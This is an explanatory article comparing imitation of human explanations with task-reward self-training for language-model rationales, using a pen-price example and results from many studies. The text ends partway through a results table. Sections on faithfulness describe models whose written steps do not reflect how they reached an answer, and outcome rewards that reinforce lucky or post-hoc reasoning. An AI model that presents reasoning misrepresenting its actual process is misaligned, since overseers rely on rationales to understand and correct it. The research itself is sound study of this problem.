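# Training a Model's Written Reasoning on Task Success Instead of Human Explanations

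## What a rationale is and the two ways to train one

A rationale, also called a chain of thought, is text in which a language model works through a question before it gives an answer. Developers can train a model to write rationales in two ways. In the first, people write explanations and training makes the model more likely to produce the same words. In the second, the model writes its own rationales and training reinforces those that end in a correct answer. The choice affects more than accuracy because people also read rationales to find out how a model reached its answer, and a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on what the rationale says.

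### A language model as a distribution over text

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all the finite strings that a finite set of symbols can form. In practice the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody could list a probability for every string, so the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, including a special token that marks the end. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. If a model gives 0.5 to the first token of a two-token reply, 0.8 to the second and 0.5 to stopping there, the reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

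The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that such a model can evaluate an existing text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model can also sample a new text by repeatedly drawing a next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adding it to the end. Imitation relies on evaluating text, and reward training relies on sampling it.

Both kinds of training usually start from a model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on narrower material. It gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) from which the model computes its probabilities, so that certain strings become more probable. Other strings become less probable because the probabilities must add up to one. Fine-tuning does not insert a rule or a fact at a known place in the model.

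### Rationales, and an example with pens

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) describes a rationale as text that sets out a sequence of reasoning steps leading to an answer. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example for the question of whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The rationale is that the museum is in New York, over 6,000 miles from Tokyo, and the answer that follows is "no".

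Call the question x, the rationale z and the answer y. The model writes z first and then y, in one continuous string, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens can depend on the rationale as well as on the question. Many different rationales may lead to the same answer. The total probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

Phan and colleagues mostly treat the second factor as either 0 or 1, reasoning that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. The same simplification applies to the example below, which returns in later sections.

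Suppose a model is asked, "Three pens cost $2. What do six pens cost?" and writes one of three rationales. With probability 0.2, it divides six by three to get two lots of pens, then multiplies by $2 to reach $4. With probability 0.1, it subtracts 2 from 6 and also reaches 4, by luck. With probability 0.7, it multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12.

A person might explain the same problem by writing "Six pens is two lots of three, and each lot is $2, so $4." The model would produce exactly that string about once in a million attempts, so the sums below ignore it. A probability this low is normal, because a model that gives each token in a twenty-token explanation a probability of one half will produce the whole string about once in a million attempts.

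### The two objectives

Training needs a quantity to push up or down. For imitation it is the log-probability of one fixed reference explanation, z_ref. For reward training it is the average reward R(y) over rationales and answers that the model samples for itself:

- Imitation: maximise log p(z_ref | x)
- Reward training: maximise E[R(y)], with z and y sampled from p(z, y | x)

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes both objectives in a common notation, which makes it easy to see that they differ in where the text comes from. Imitation uses a fixed set of demonstrations, while reward training uses text the model generates, which changes as the model changes.

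Imitation is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) defines the SFT loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's solution, which equals the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. An event of probability 1/e, or about 0.37, has a loss of one nat, and a certain event has a loss of zero. The person's explanation of the pens, at one in a million, has a loss of −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8 nats. If the person had happened to write the model's own sound rationale, which has a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been −ln(0.2), or about 1.6 nats. The arithmetic is equally good in both explanations, so the difference of about 12 nats is a penalty for not using the person's words.

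| Text before the answer | Probability | Answer | Steps correct? | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.2 | 4 | yes | 1 |
| 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.1 | 4 | no | 1 |
| 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.7 | 12 | no | 0 |
| The person's explanation | about 0.000001 | 4 | yes | 1 |

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the likelihood objective used in imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

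People also explain the same thing differently. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asked people to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and collected three explanations per case for part of the data. They compared the third explanation with the first two using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases and gives identical texts a score of 100. The human explanations scored 22.5, and explanations from a model trained on the data scored 22.4. But in a sample of cases where the model had chosen the right label, only about 35% of its explanations were correct, so closeness to a person's wording was a poor guide to whether an explanation was right.

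Training on one reference also affects the alternatives. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves this for a setup where each candidate text has a separate score, and the scores are turned into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A training step on the reference then lowers every other candidate's score in proportion to that candidate's current probability, whether or not the candidate is valid. In the pen example, the step lowers the score of the sound rationale (probability 0.2) twice as much as that of the lucky one (0.1). However, a real model computes all the scores from the same parameters, so learning the person's explanation may well make a sound rationale in other words more likely too.

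*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) constructs a case in which imitation selects the worse of two models. Each question has two good responses and one wrong one, and the demonstrator chooses evenly between the good ones. Model A splits its probability evenly between the two good responses, so it is never wrong. Model B gives 5/8 to whichever response the demonstrator happened to show, 1/8 to the other good one and 1/4 to the wrong one. On the demonstrations, A's loss is −ln(1/2), or 0.69 nats, and B's is −ln(5/8), or 0.47. Imitation therefore selects B, even though B is wrong a quarter of the time. This happens because the imitation loss depends only on the probability of the response the demonstrator gave, not on how the model divides the rest between good and wrong responses. The case is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

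The task reward is a score that depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The average of this 0-or-1 reward is the probability of success, which for the pens is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Phan and colleagues maximise the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training questions. The person's wording no longer matters, because any text that leads to 4 gets the full reward.

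But the sound rationale and the lucky one receive the same reward. A model that wrote "6 − 2 = 4" every time would have an average reward of 1 on this question, and further training on it could not improve the score. Other questions may expose the flaw: with nine pens, subtracting 2 gives 7, but the right answer is 6. The reward therefore distinguishes good reasoning from bad only if the bad reasoning leads to a wrong answer on some question in the training set.

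### What data each one needs

Imitation needs a reference explanation for every training question, and these are expensive. The e-SNLI project paid 6,325 workers to explain sentence pairs from an existing set of 570,000. Workers had to highlight the words that mattered, then write an explanation using at least half of them. Browser checks blocked very short answers and plain copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues then replaced the 11% of explanations that followed an uninformative template. They still estimated an error rate of 9.6% after grading 1,000 explanations by hand. Reference explanations can also come from a model. Ramnath and colleagues first trained their small models on rationales from the much larger GPT-3, keeping only those that had led GPT-3 to the right answer.

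Reward training needs questions, reference answers and a way to compare the two, which Phan and colleagues note are more readily available than worked explanations. For some tasks, a program can replace the reference answer. To train its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek-AI (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) checked mathematical answers by rule and ran the model's programs against test cases. It also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but did not constrain what the model wrote there. Unlike imitation, reward training requires that the model already succeed some of the time. A model that never answered 4 would have no successful attempt for training to reinforce.

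### Plausible, faithful and sound

A rationale can be good in several senses, and neither objective covers them all. The usual starting point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output). A rationale can also be sound, meaning that its steps are correct, whether or not the model relied on them.

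The rationale "Pens are $2 and there are six of them, so 6 × 2 = 12" is plausible to a reader who misses the word "three", but it is not sound. It may still be faithful. If the model did get its answer by multiplying six by two, the text is an accurate record of the mistake, and a reader could use it to find out what went wrong. The rationale "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4" is sound regardless of who writes it or why.

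The same correct steps can also be unfaithful. Suppose the pen question appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model now produces 4 from memory. Asked to show its reasoning, it writes the division and multiplication correctly, but it would have answered 4 without them. Many tests of faithfulness check for this by removing or altering the written steps. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the question through the written rationale to the answer, and unfaithful when the model can also go directly from the question to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that reasoning can be easy for an outsider to check but have no causal link to the final answer.

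Usage varies between papers, especially for "plausible". Ramnath and colleagues call a rationale plausible if it makes sense on its own, and give "Cows can fly" as one that fails. Their meaning is closer to "true" than to "convincing". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for reasoning that appears coherent, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid, which is close to the sense used here.

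A correct answer is weak evidence of a faithful rationale. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label rationales from four models on questions in logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. The experts judged 185 of the 790 rationales with correct answers unfaithful (23%), and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful (48%). The two experts agreed closely, but they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, because nobody could observe the models' actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued five years earlier that people who judge faithfulness by reading an explanation are measuring its plausibility instead. If that is right, the percentages are a rough indication at best, and the experts would miss a case like the memorised pen answer, since its text contains nothing suspicious.

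Imitation does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that training a system on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. The task reward does not guarantee it either, because a model that recalls the 4 and then writes out the division scores 1, the same as a model that needs the division to get the 4.

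## Choosing between human explanations and task reward

Neither imitating human explanations nor training on task reward guarantees a faithful rationale, so developers have mostly chosen between them based on how often the model answers correctly, how often its written steps are sound, and how much the training data costs. Many of the direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Their percentages are out of date, but newer experiments have mostly led to the same conclusions.

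### Imitation in practice

Camburu and colleagues trained models on e-SNLI, their 2018 collection of human explanations for why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The workers who wrote the explanations saw the correct label first, so they were justifying a known answer. Their explanations were worst when the second sentence followed from the first. About 20% of those were faulty, often because the worker gave only one of the reasons needed. A model that imitates the explanations also learns from these faults.

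In the first arrangement, a network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. A whole explanation has a much larger loss than a single label, so Camburu and colleagues had to weight the two losses to compensate. The network chose the right label 83.96% of the time, against 84.01% for a network trained without explanations, so learning to explain barely changed accuracy.

In the second arrangement, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 50%, and to 64% when the network could also look back at individual words in the two sentences.

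The 64% model strengthens the case against scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference. Its BLEU score was 27.6, well above the 22.5 for human explanations, but about a third of its explanations were wrong. Changing a single word would have corrected one wrong 20-word explanation, and a change that small has little effect on a score based on overlap. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand.

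Explanations did have one advantage over labels because they are harder to guess. Certain words can give a label away, such as "nobody" in the second sentence, which usually means a contradiction. A network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, and a reward for correct labels would have reinforced all 66. A similar network wrote only about 7 correct explanations out of 100.

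### Accuracy and sound steps compared

Prompting experiments gave an early sign that people's explanations might not suit models. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few solved examples with human-written rationales before each question. When they replaced one of those rationales with one the model had written, accuracy often rose. On e-SNLI, the human-written rationales gave significantly worse results than no rationales. These experiments involved no training, so they show only which rationales help in a prompt.

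Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with human solutions. For imitation, they fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,100 human solutions. For the task reward, they used self-training on the same starting model. They showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

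They reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters judged trace error on 200 solutions per model.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) picked one. The outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right. The step reward model, trained on people's marks, predicted whether the steps so far were correct. Some runs also used these scores as the reward in training.

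| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five examples in the prompt | majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| Self-training | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then self-training | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Self-training | outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
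| Imitation | outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation, then self-training | outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | step model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reward from the outcome model | outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome model | outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reward from the step model | step model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

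With a majority vote, self-training and imitation had almost the same final-answer error (23.5% and 22.3%). Self-training had lower error when each model gave a single answer, choosing the most probable token at each step (36.4% against 41.1%). It also needed much less labeling, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution is hundreds.

Reasoning errors were more common after self-training, with a trace error of 19.8% compared with 11.4% after imitation. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The self-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer. The size of the gap in trace error is uncertain because the two methods' ranges in the table overlap. The low end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that either marked.

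Uesato and colleagues did not expect the outcome reward model, which was trained only on final answers, to agree more with people's judgements of the steps (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training on the reward model's scores narrowed the gap, cutting trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without imitation of the human solutions. But they warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

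In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for the model's own solutions in harder maths. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on competition maths and introductory programming problems, using either human solutions or a form of self-training called ReST-EM. Self-training did substantially better, but it also had up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data usually had one.

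They therefore ran a matched test on the roughly 5,000 maths questions, out of 7,500, for which they had at least one correct model-written solution. One run trained on one human solution per question, and the other on a randomly chosen correct model-written solution. Training on the model-written solutions still gave higher accuracy. Both runs used the same number of solutions, but the test left out every question the model had failed to solve, where a human solution has most to add. It also scored only final answers, so it does not show whether the steps were sound.

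Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better than human-written ones because they are closer to what the model would write itself. But the solutions did not have to come from the same model, since a smaller PaLM 2 model also did better after training on the larger model's solutions than after training on human-written ones.

Imitation can do worse than reinforcement learning even when the text to imitate is synthetic, so human authorship does not fully explain the gap. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares the two methods on abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of observations. One copy of each model imitated synthetic rationales, and another was rewarded for correct answers to the same pool of tasks. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. Some of its advantage probably comes from practising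 on the model's own attempts. Later sections describe two more comparisons with human solutions, one by Phan and colleagues and one that uses preference pairs.

### Why human solutions teach models less well

Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap. The one with the best experimental support is that human text is improbable under the model, and training effort goes into copying its wording. Another is that people write up a solution after they have solved the problem and leave out the search that led to it. A third is that different people write in different styles.

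Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two small models on sets of up to 1,000 examples. One of them, Mistral-7B, scored 41.3% on GSM8K before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions. The human solutions also had much higher perplexity than GPT-4's. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model.

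GPT-4 may simply have written better solutions, so Ren and colleagues had it paraphrase its own answers, which changed their perplexity but not their content. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the more probable versions (perplexity 2.1) and 23.1% on the less probable ones (perplexity 4.7). On common-sense questions, the difference was only two points.

They also had Mistral rewrite the human GSM8K solutions in its own style and kept the 74% that ended in the right answer. Training on these rewrites gave 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for the full set of original solutions. No stronger model was involved, so this is good evidence that the form of the human solutions was limiting Mistral's performance.

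Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how familiar a text is. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it doesn't account for other ways of saying the same thing. For example, the model is very unlikely to write the person's explanation of the pens word for word, but it often reaches $4 by the same reasoning.

The paraphrase results also give some support to the idea that when a model is trained to copy explanations, part of the training goes toward matching their wording. Both versions had the same content, so the extra loss on the less probable version came only from its wording, and the model trained on that version learned less algebra. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not track what the model learned from each word.

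Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to make human solutions show the search that led to them. They asked former maths competitors to solve 50 problems and describe their thinking in detail. They then revised the solutions three times. The second version had headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles and new attempts, and the third added simple special cases. The fourth put the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them, because people write up solutions after solving the problem. Finally, they had a language model edit the fourth version, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set.

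| Training data for the 50 problems | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Second version, with marked phases | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Third version, with special cases | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Fourth version, in order of discovery | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model following instructions | 7.8% | 18.0% |
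| Fourth version, edited by a model that also saw examples | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | 19.3% | 33.6% |

None of the three human revisions helped, which suggests that missing search isn't the main problem, although a search reconstructed later may differ from a real one. Du and colleagues also removed the ten most common phrases that signal a search, such as "but wait", from the reasoning model's solutions. This made little difference, and training on the edited solutions still gave 18.7%. Length doesn't explain the gap between human and model solutions, since the human solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens and a set of model solutions averaging 2,400 gave 19.7%. Even model solutions with wrong final answers gave 21.2%.

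Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions were hard to learn from partly because several people had written them in different styles. Accuracy rose with the edited versions, which a single model had made more uniform, and this fits their idea. But the effect of style remains a hypothesis, because one of the edits also cut the average length by more than half, and they did not compare solutions by one author with solutions by many.

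The QwQ solutions also came from a specialised reasoning model, so the gap in the table doesn't only reflect the difference between human and machine solutions. Training on thousands of solutions from an ordinary Qwen model gave only about 12%.

The steps that human explanations skip may matter more than the search they leave out. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, note that experts write for readers who can fill in gaps. A phrase like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" omits calculations that a model may need to write out. But more detail isn't enough on its own. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand human GSM8K solutions step by step in the original style. Mistral reached 50.6% when trained on these, compared with 59.7% when trained on GPT-4's own, much shorter answers.

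People and models also use different methods. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model solutions to 4,895 hard maths problems. People more often used symmetry and drew extra lines in figures, while models more often used algebra and coordinates. The difference was largest in geometry.

Liang and colleagues then gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint. Hints to set up coordinates or work through separate cases were often more useful when they came from model solutions, while hints about similar triangles or prime factors were more reliable when they came from human solutions. The models received these hints while answering, so the experiment does not test what models learn in training. But it suggests that models can use some human ideas better than their own, so the content of human solutions is probably not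 the whole problem.

### When human explanations are worth having

A model can learn much more from fully worked solutions than from standard, terse ones. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on past problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. The model scored 6.7% before fine-tuning, 5.6% after training on 1,000 standard solutions, and 18.9% after training on only 100 fully worked ones.

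The study was small, with 30 test questions asked three times each, so the difference is about 17 correct answers out of 90 versus 5. The worked solutions were also only partly human. The first author was the annotator. The process started with a recording of someone thinking aloud, then language models added more brainstorming and checking, and human editors revised the result. Ren and colleagues and Du and colleagues also got better results from human solutions after a model reworded them.

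Human explanations can also work better when right answers are easy to reach by luck. Ren and colleagues found that Mistral scored 68.0% on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, after training on human explanations, and 58.6% after training on its own correct attempts. They read those attempts and found that many had reached the right option without sound reasoning. The lucky "6 − 2 = 4" in the pen example is the same problem, which is probably more common when there are only a few options.

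On very hard problems, where the model has no successes to reinforce, plain imitation is not a reliable substitute for the task reward. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that imitating long demonstrations on a difficult maths set made a model worse. Its method instead rewards each step for resembling the expert's, which gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

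Mendes and colleagues instead changed the expert solutions. They collected 417 AIME problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Training the model to imitate the unchanged solutions made it worse on new problems. Reinforcement learning with many attempts per problem also made it worse, apparently because the model overfitted to a few lucky successes.

Training on expert solutions worked when the same model first rewrote each one in detail and then trained on the rewritten version. The loss also discouraged the model from jumping straight to results it had seen in the solution. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this method raised the chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. When the model saw only the right answer and had to invent a justification, training on those justifications made it worse, so the experts' reasoning must have contributed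 to the improvement.

The same method works for problems whose answers a program cannot easily score. Mendes and colleagues used it on 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions from a maths coach. Afterwards, larger Qwen models did about as well on maths tests as before, using half as many reasoning tokens.

For tasks that always follow the same procedure, a small number of explanations may be enough. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained a model to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. They paid eight annotators to write 10,000 rationales for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. Results barely changed when they used a tenth as many or corrupted a quarter of them. Rationales from a language model given instructions on the procedure worked about as well as a human set ten times larger. In tasks like this, people mainly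 need to supply the procedure, which they can write down once. Pang and colleagues do not expect this to hold for varied maths or programming problems, which need a different approach each time.

Finally, sometimes the user wants the explanation itself. A student who reads a solution with a right answer and a wrong step may learn the wrong step. Uesato and colleagues recommend supervising the steps in such cases. Training the model to imitate human explanations is one way to do that, provided that people then read and grade the model's explanations, as Camburu and colleagues did.

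The table below matches these conditions to methods. Most rows are based on one or two studies, usually of maths, so they are starting points for a developer's own tests.

| Data and checks available | Method they favour |
|---|---|
| Reference answers or automatic tests, and the model sometimes succeeds | Task reward |
| Reference answers, and readers will rely on the steps | Imitation, then a reward model that checks the steps |
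| Answers that are easy to guess, and good human explanations | Imitation, or task reward with a separate check on the steps |
| Expert solutions to problems the model never solves | Imitation, after the model has rewritten the solutions in detail |
| Proofs or other work with no answer that a program can check | Imitation of rewritten expert solutions |
| A fixed procedure and a way to check answers | Imitation of a few rationales that follow the procedure, then task reward |
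| Human explanations, when the explanation is the product | Imitation, with people grading the results |

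## Sampling rationales and keeping those that reach the right answer

With self-training, a developer who has reference answers but no explanations can train a model on its own rationales that reach the right answer. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they sample rationales and how they handle questions the model gets wrong.

### The loop in STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave the first clear statement of the method. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with reference answers, and about ten worked examples. Each round has five steps:

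1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program keeps the rationale if the answer matches the reference answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint.
4. The program keeps the second attempt if it ends in the right answer. It deletes the hint, so the example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
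5. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to limit overfitting, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM uses the same loop but draws many random samples per question and gives no hints.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options.

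| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Hints raised the share of CommonsenseQA training questions with a usable rationale from 70% to 87%, but on GSM8K they supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the questions.

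The loop can start only if the model already solves some problems. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start it even on addition. GPT-J could, but without hints it learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add shorter ones. With hints it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

When answers are easy to guess, a poor rationale can still end in the right one. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, and picking the option closest in meaning to the question is right about 30% of the time. In the rationales for some correct answers, the model asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that one option had it, without explaining why.

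To limit lucky successes, Zelikman and colleagues took one sample per question and had the model choose the most probable token at each step. More random sampling produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on those gave worse models. But a model that always chooses the most probable token would write the same rationale every time. In the pen example, that rationale is "6 × 2 = 12", so the question would yield no training data without a hint.

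### The rationale as a hidden variable

Phan and colleagues derive self-training from probability theory. The training data contain the question x and the answer y but not the rationale z, so z is a hidden (or latent) variable. The aim is to raise log p(y | x). As before, p(y | x) is a sum over rationales, here of p(z | x) · c(z, y), where c(z, y) is 1 if the rationale z ends in the answer y and 0 otherwise.

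Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of the log-probability works out as follows:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x)

= Σ_z c(z, y) · p(z | x) · ∇ log p(z | x) / p(y | x)

= Σ_z p(z | x, y) · ∇ log p(z | x)

The first line uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The second applies the same rule in reverse to each rationale, replacing ∇p with p · ∇ log p. The third uses Bayes' rule, by which c(z, y) · p(z | x) / p(y | x) is the probability that the model wrote z, given that it reached y.

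The term ∇ log p(z | x) is the update we would use to train the model to imitate z if z were a reference explanation. The gradient is therefore an average of imitation updates on the model's own rationales, weighted by how often each one occurs among the successes. Sampling rationales and discarding those with wrong answers leaves rationales in these proportions.

On the pens problem, the model reaches $4 with probability 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the sound rationale and 0.1 from the lucky "6 − 2 = 4". The kept set is therefore two-thirds sound (0.2 / 0.3) and one-third flawed (0.1 / 0.3), whereas only a fifth of the unfiltered samples were sound. This improvement comes entirely from removing the rationales that end in 12. Sound rationales still outnumber lucky ones by two to one, as they did before filtering.

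More rounds would not help on this question. If fine-tuning reproduced the kept set exactly, the new model would always answer $4, but a third of its rationales would still be flawed.

### Why the logarithm matters for hard questions

Developers could also maximise the average reward, which is p(y | x) itself. The two gradients point the same way for any single question, but they differ in size by a factor of p(y | x):

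∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x)

The factor matters when a model trains on many questions at once. Suppose a training step could double the success rate on one of two questions, either from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Improving the easier question raises the average reward 40 times as much, but the logarithm of the success rate rises by ln 2 in either case. A model that maximises plain reward therefore improves mainly where it already does fairly well, and it may never learn the questions it rarely solves. Phan and colleagues argue that STaR has this weakness, because Zelikman and colleagues derived it as an approximate way to maximise plain reward.

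Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse a form of self-training that samples several answers to each question, averages the updates from the correct ones, and skips the question if there are none. They show that this method nearly maximises the logarithm of the success rate, and that it gets closer as the number of samples grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with N samples and a success rate of p, a question has a weight of 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the chance that at least one sample succeeds. Under the full logarithm, the weight would be 1. For a question with a success rate of 0.01, the weight is 0.01 with one sample, 0.15 with 16 and 0.63 with 100.

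Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm. A sufficiently flexible model that reaches the maximum of either objective answers every question correctly. The choice affects only how the model gets there during training, but that can matter a great deal in practice. In the maze experiments of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a small model trained on plain reward with 128 attempts per maze did worse than one trained on the approximate logarithm with four. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters improved faster at first when trained on plain reward, but peaked after about 10 passes through the data. The model trained on the approximate logarithm overtook it at about 30 passes and kept improving.

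### TRICE: a stored rationale for every question

Sampling until a hard question yields a success is expensive. TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, avoids this by storing one rationale per question and using it again when new attempts fail. Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes a new rationale for each question in a small batch, without seeing the answer.
2. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
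3. Training makes the stored rationales more probable, skipping any question whose stored rationale is still wrong.

The replacement rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample directly. In general, the new rationale replaces the old one with probability min(1, p(y | x, z_new) / p(y | x, z_old)). When p(y | x, z) is always either 0 or 1, a new rationale that reaches the right answer always replaces the old one, and one that reaches a wrong answer never replaces one that reaches the right answer.

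In the pen example, the model produces a replacement rationale about once every 3.3 attempts, and two-thirds of the replacements are sound. For a question with a success rate of 0.01, a replacement takes about 100 attempts, but the stored rationale contributes to every update in the meantime. Hard questions therefore stay in training once the model has solved them at least once. However, the stored text may be something the current model would no longer write, which biases the update.

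TRICE also uses wrong rationales, to reduce random variation in the updates. The update for one question becomes:

∇ log p(z_stored | x) − β · ∇ log p(z_new | x)

The second term averages to zero over the model's samples because the probabilities of all rationales add up to one. Subtracting it therefore leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Phan and colleagues set β to the current success rate, which they estimate from the other questions in the batch.

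If the model solves the pens problem, its rationale becomes the stored one, and with β at 0.3 the two terms combine into a single update of weight 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it instead writes "6 × 2 = 12", the update raises the probability of the stored rationale with full weight and lowers that of the wrong one with weight 0.3. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, β approaches 1, so correct rationales barely change the model and the noise in the updates fades too. The next section describes another way to learn from wrong rationales, by pairing them with better ones.

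### How the methods compared

Phan and colleagues compared these methods using PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They used prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed in front of every prompt and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The rejection-sampling method drew four rationales per question and averaged the updates from the correct ones. It used a quarter as many questions per step to keep the amount of computation equal.

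| Training on GSM8K | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, majority of 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone, no rationales | 19.4% | not measured |
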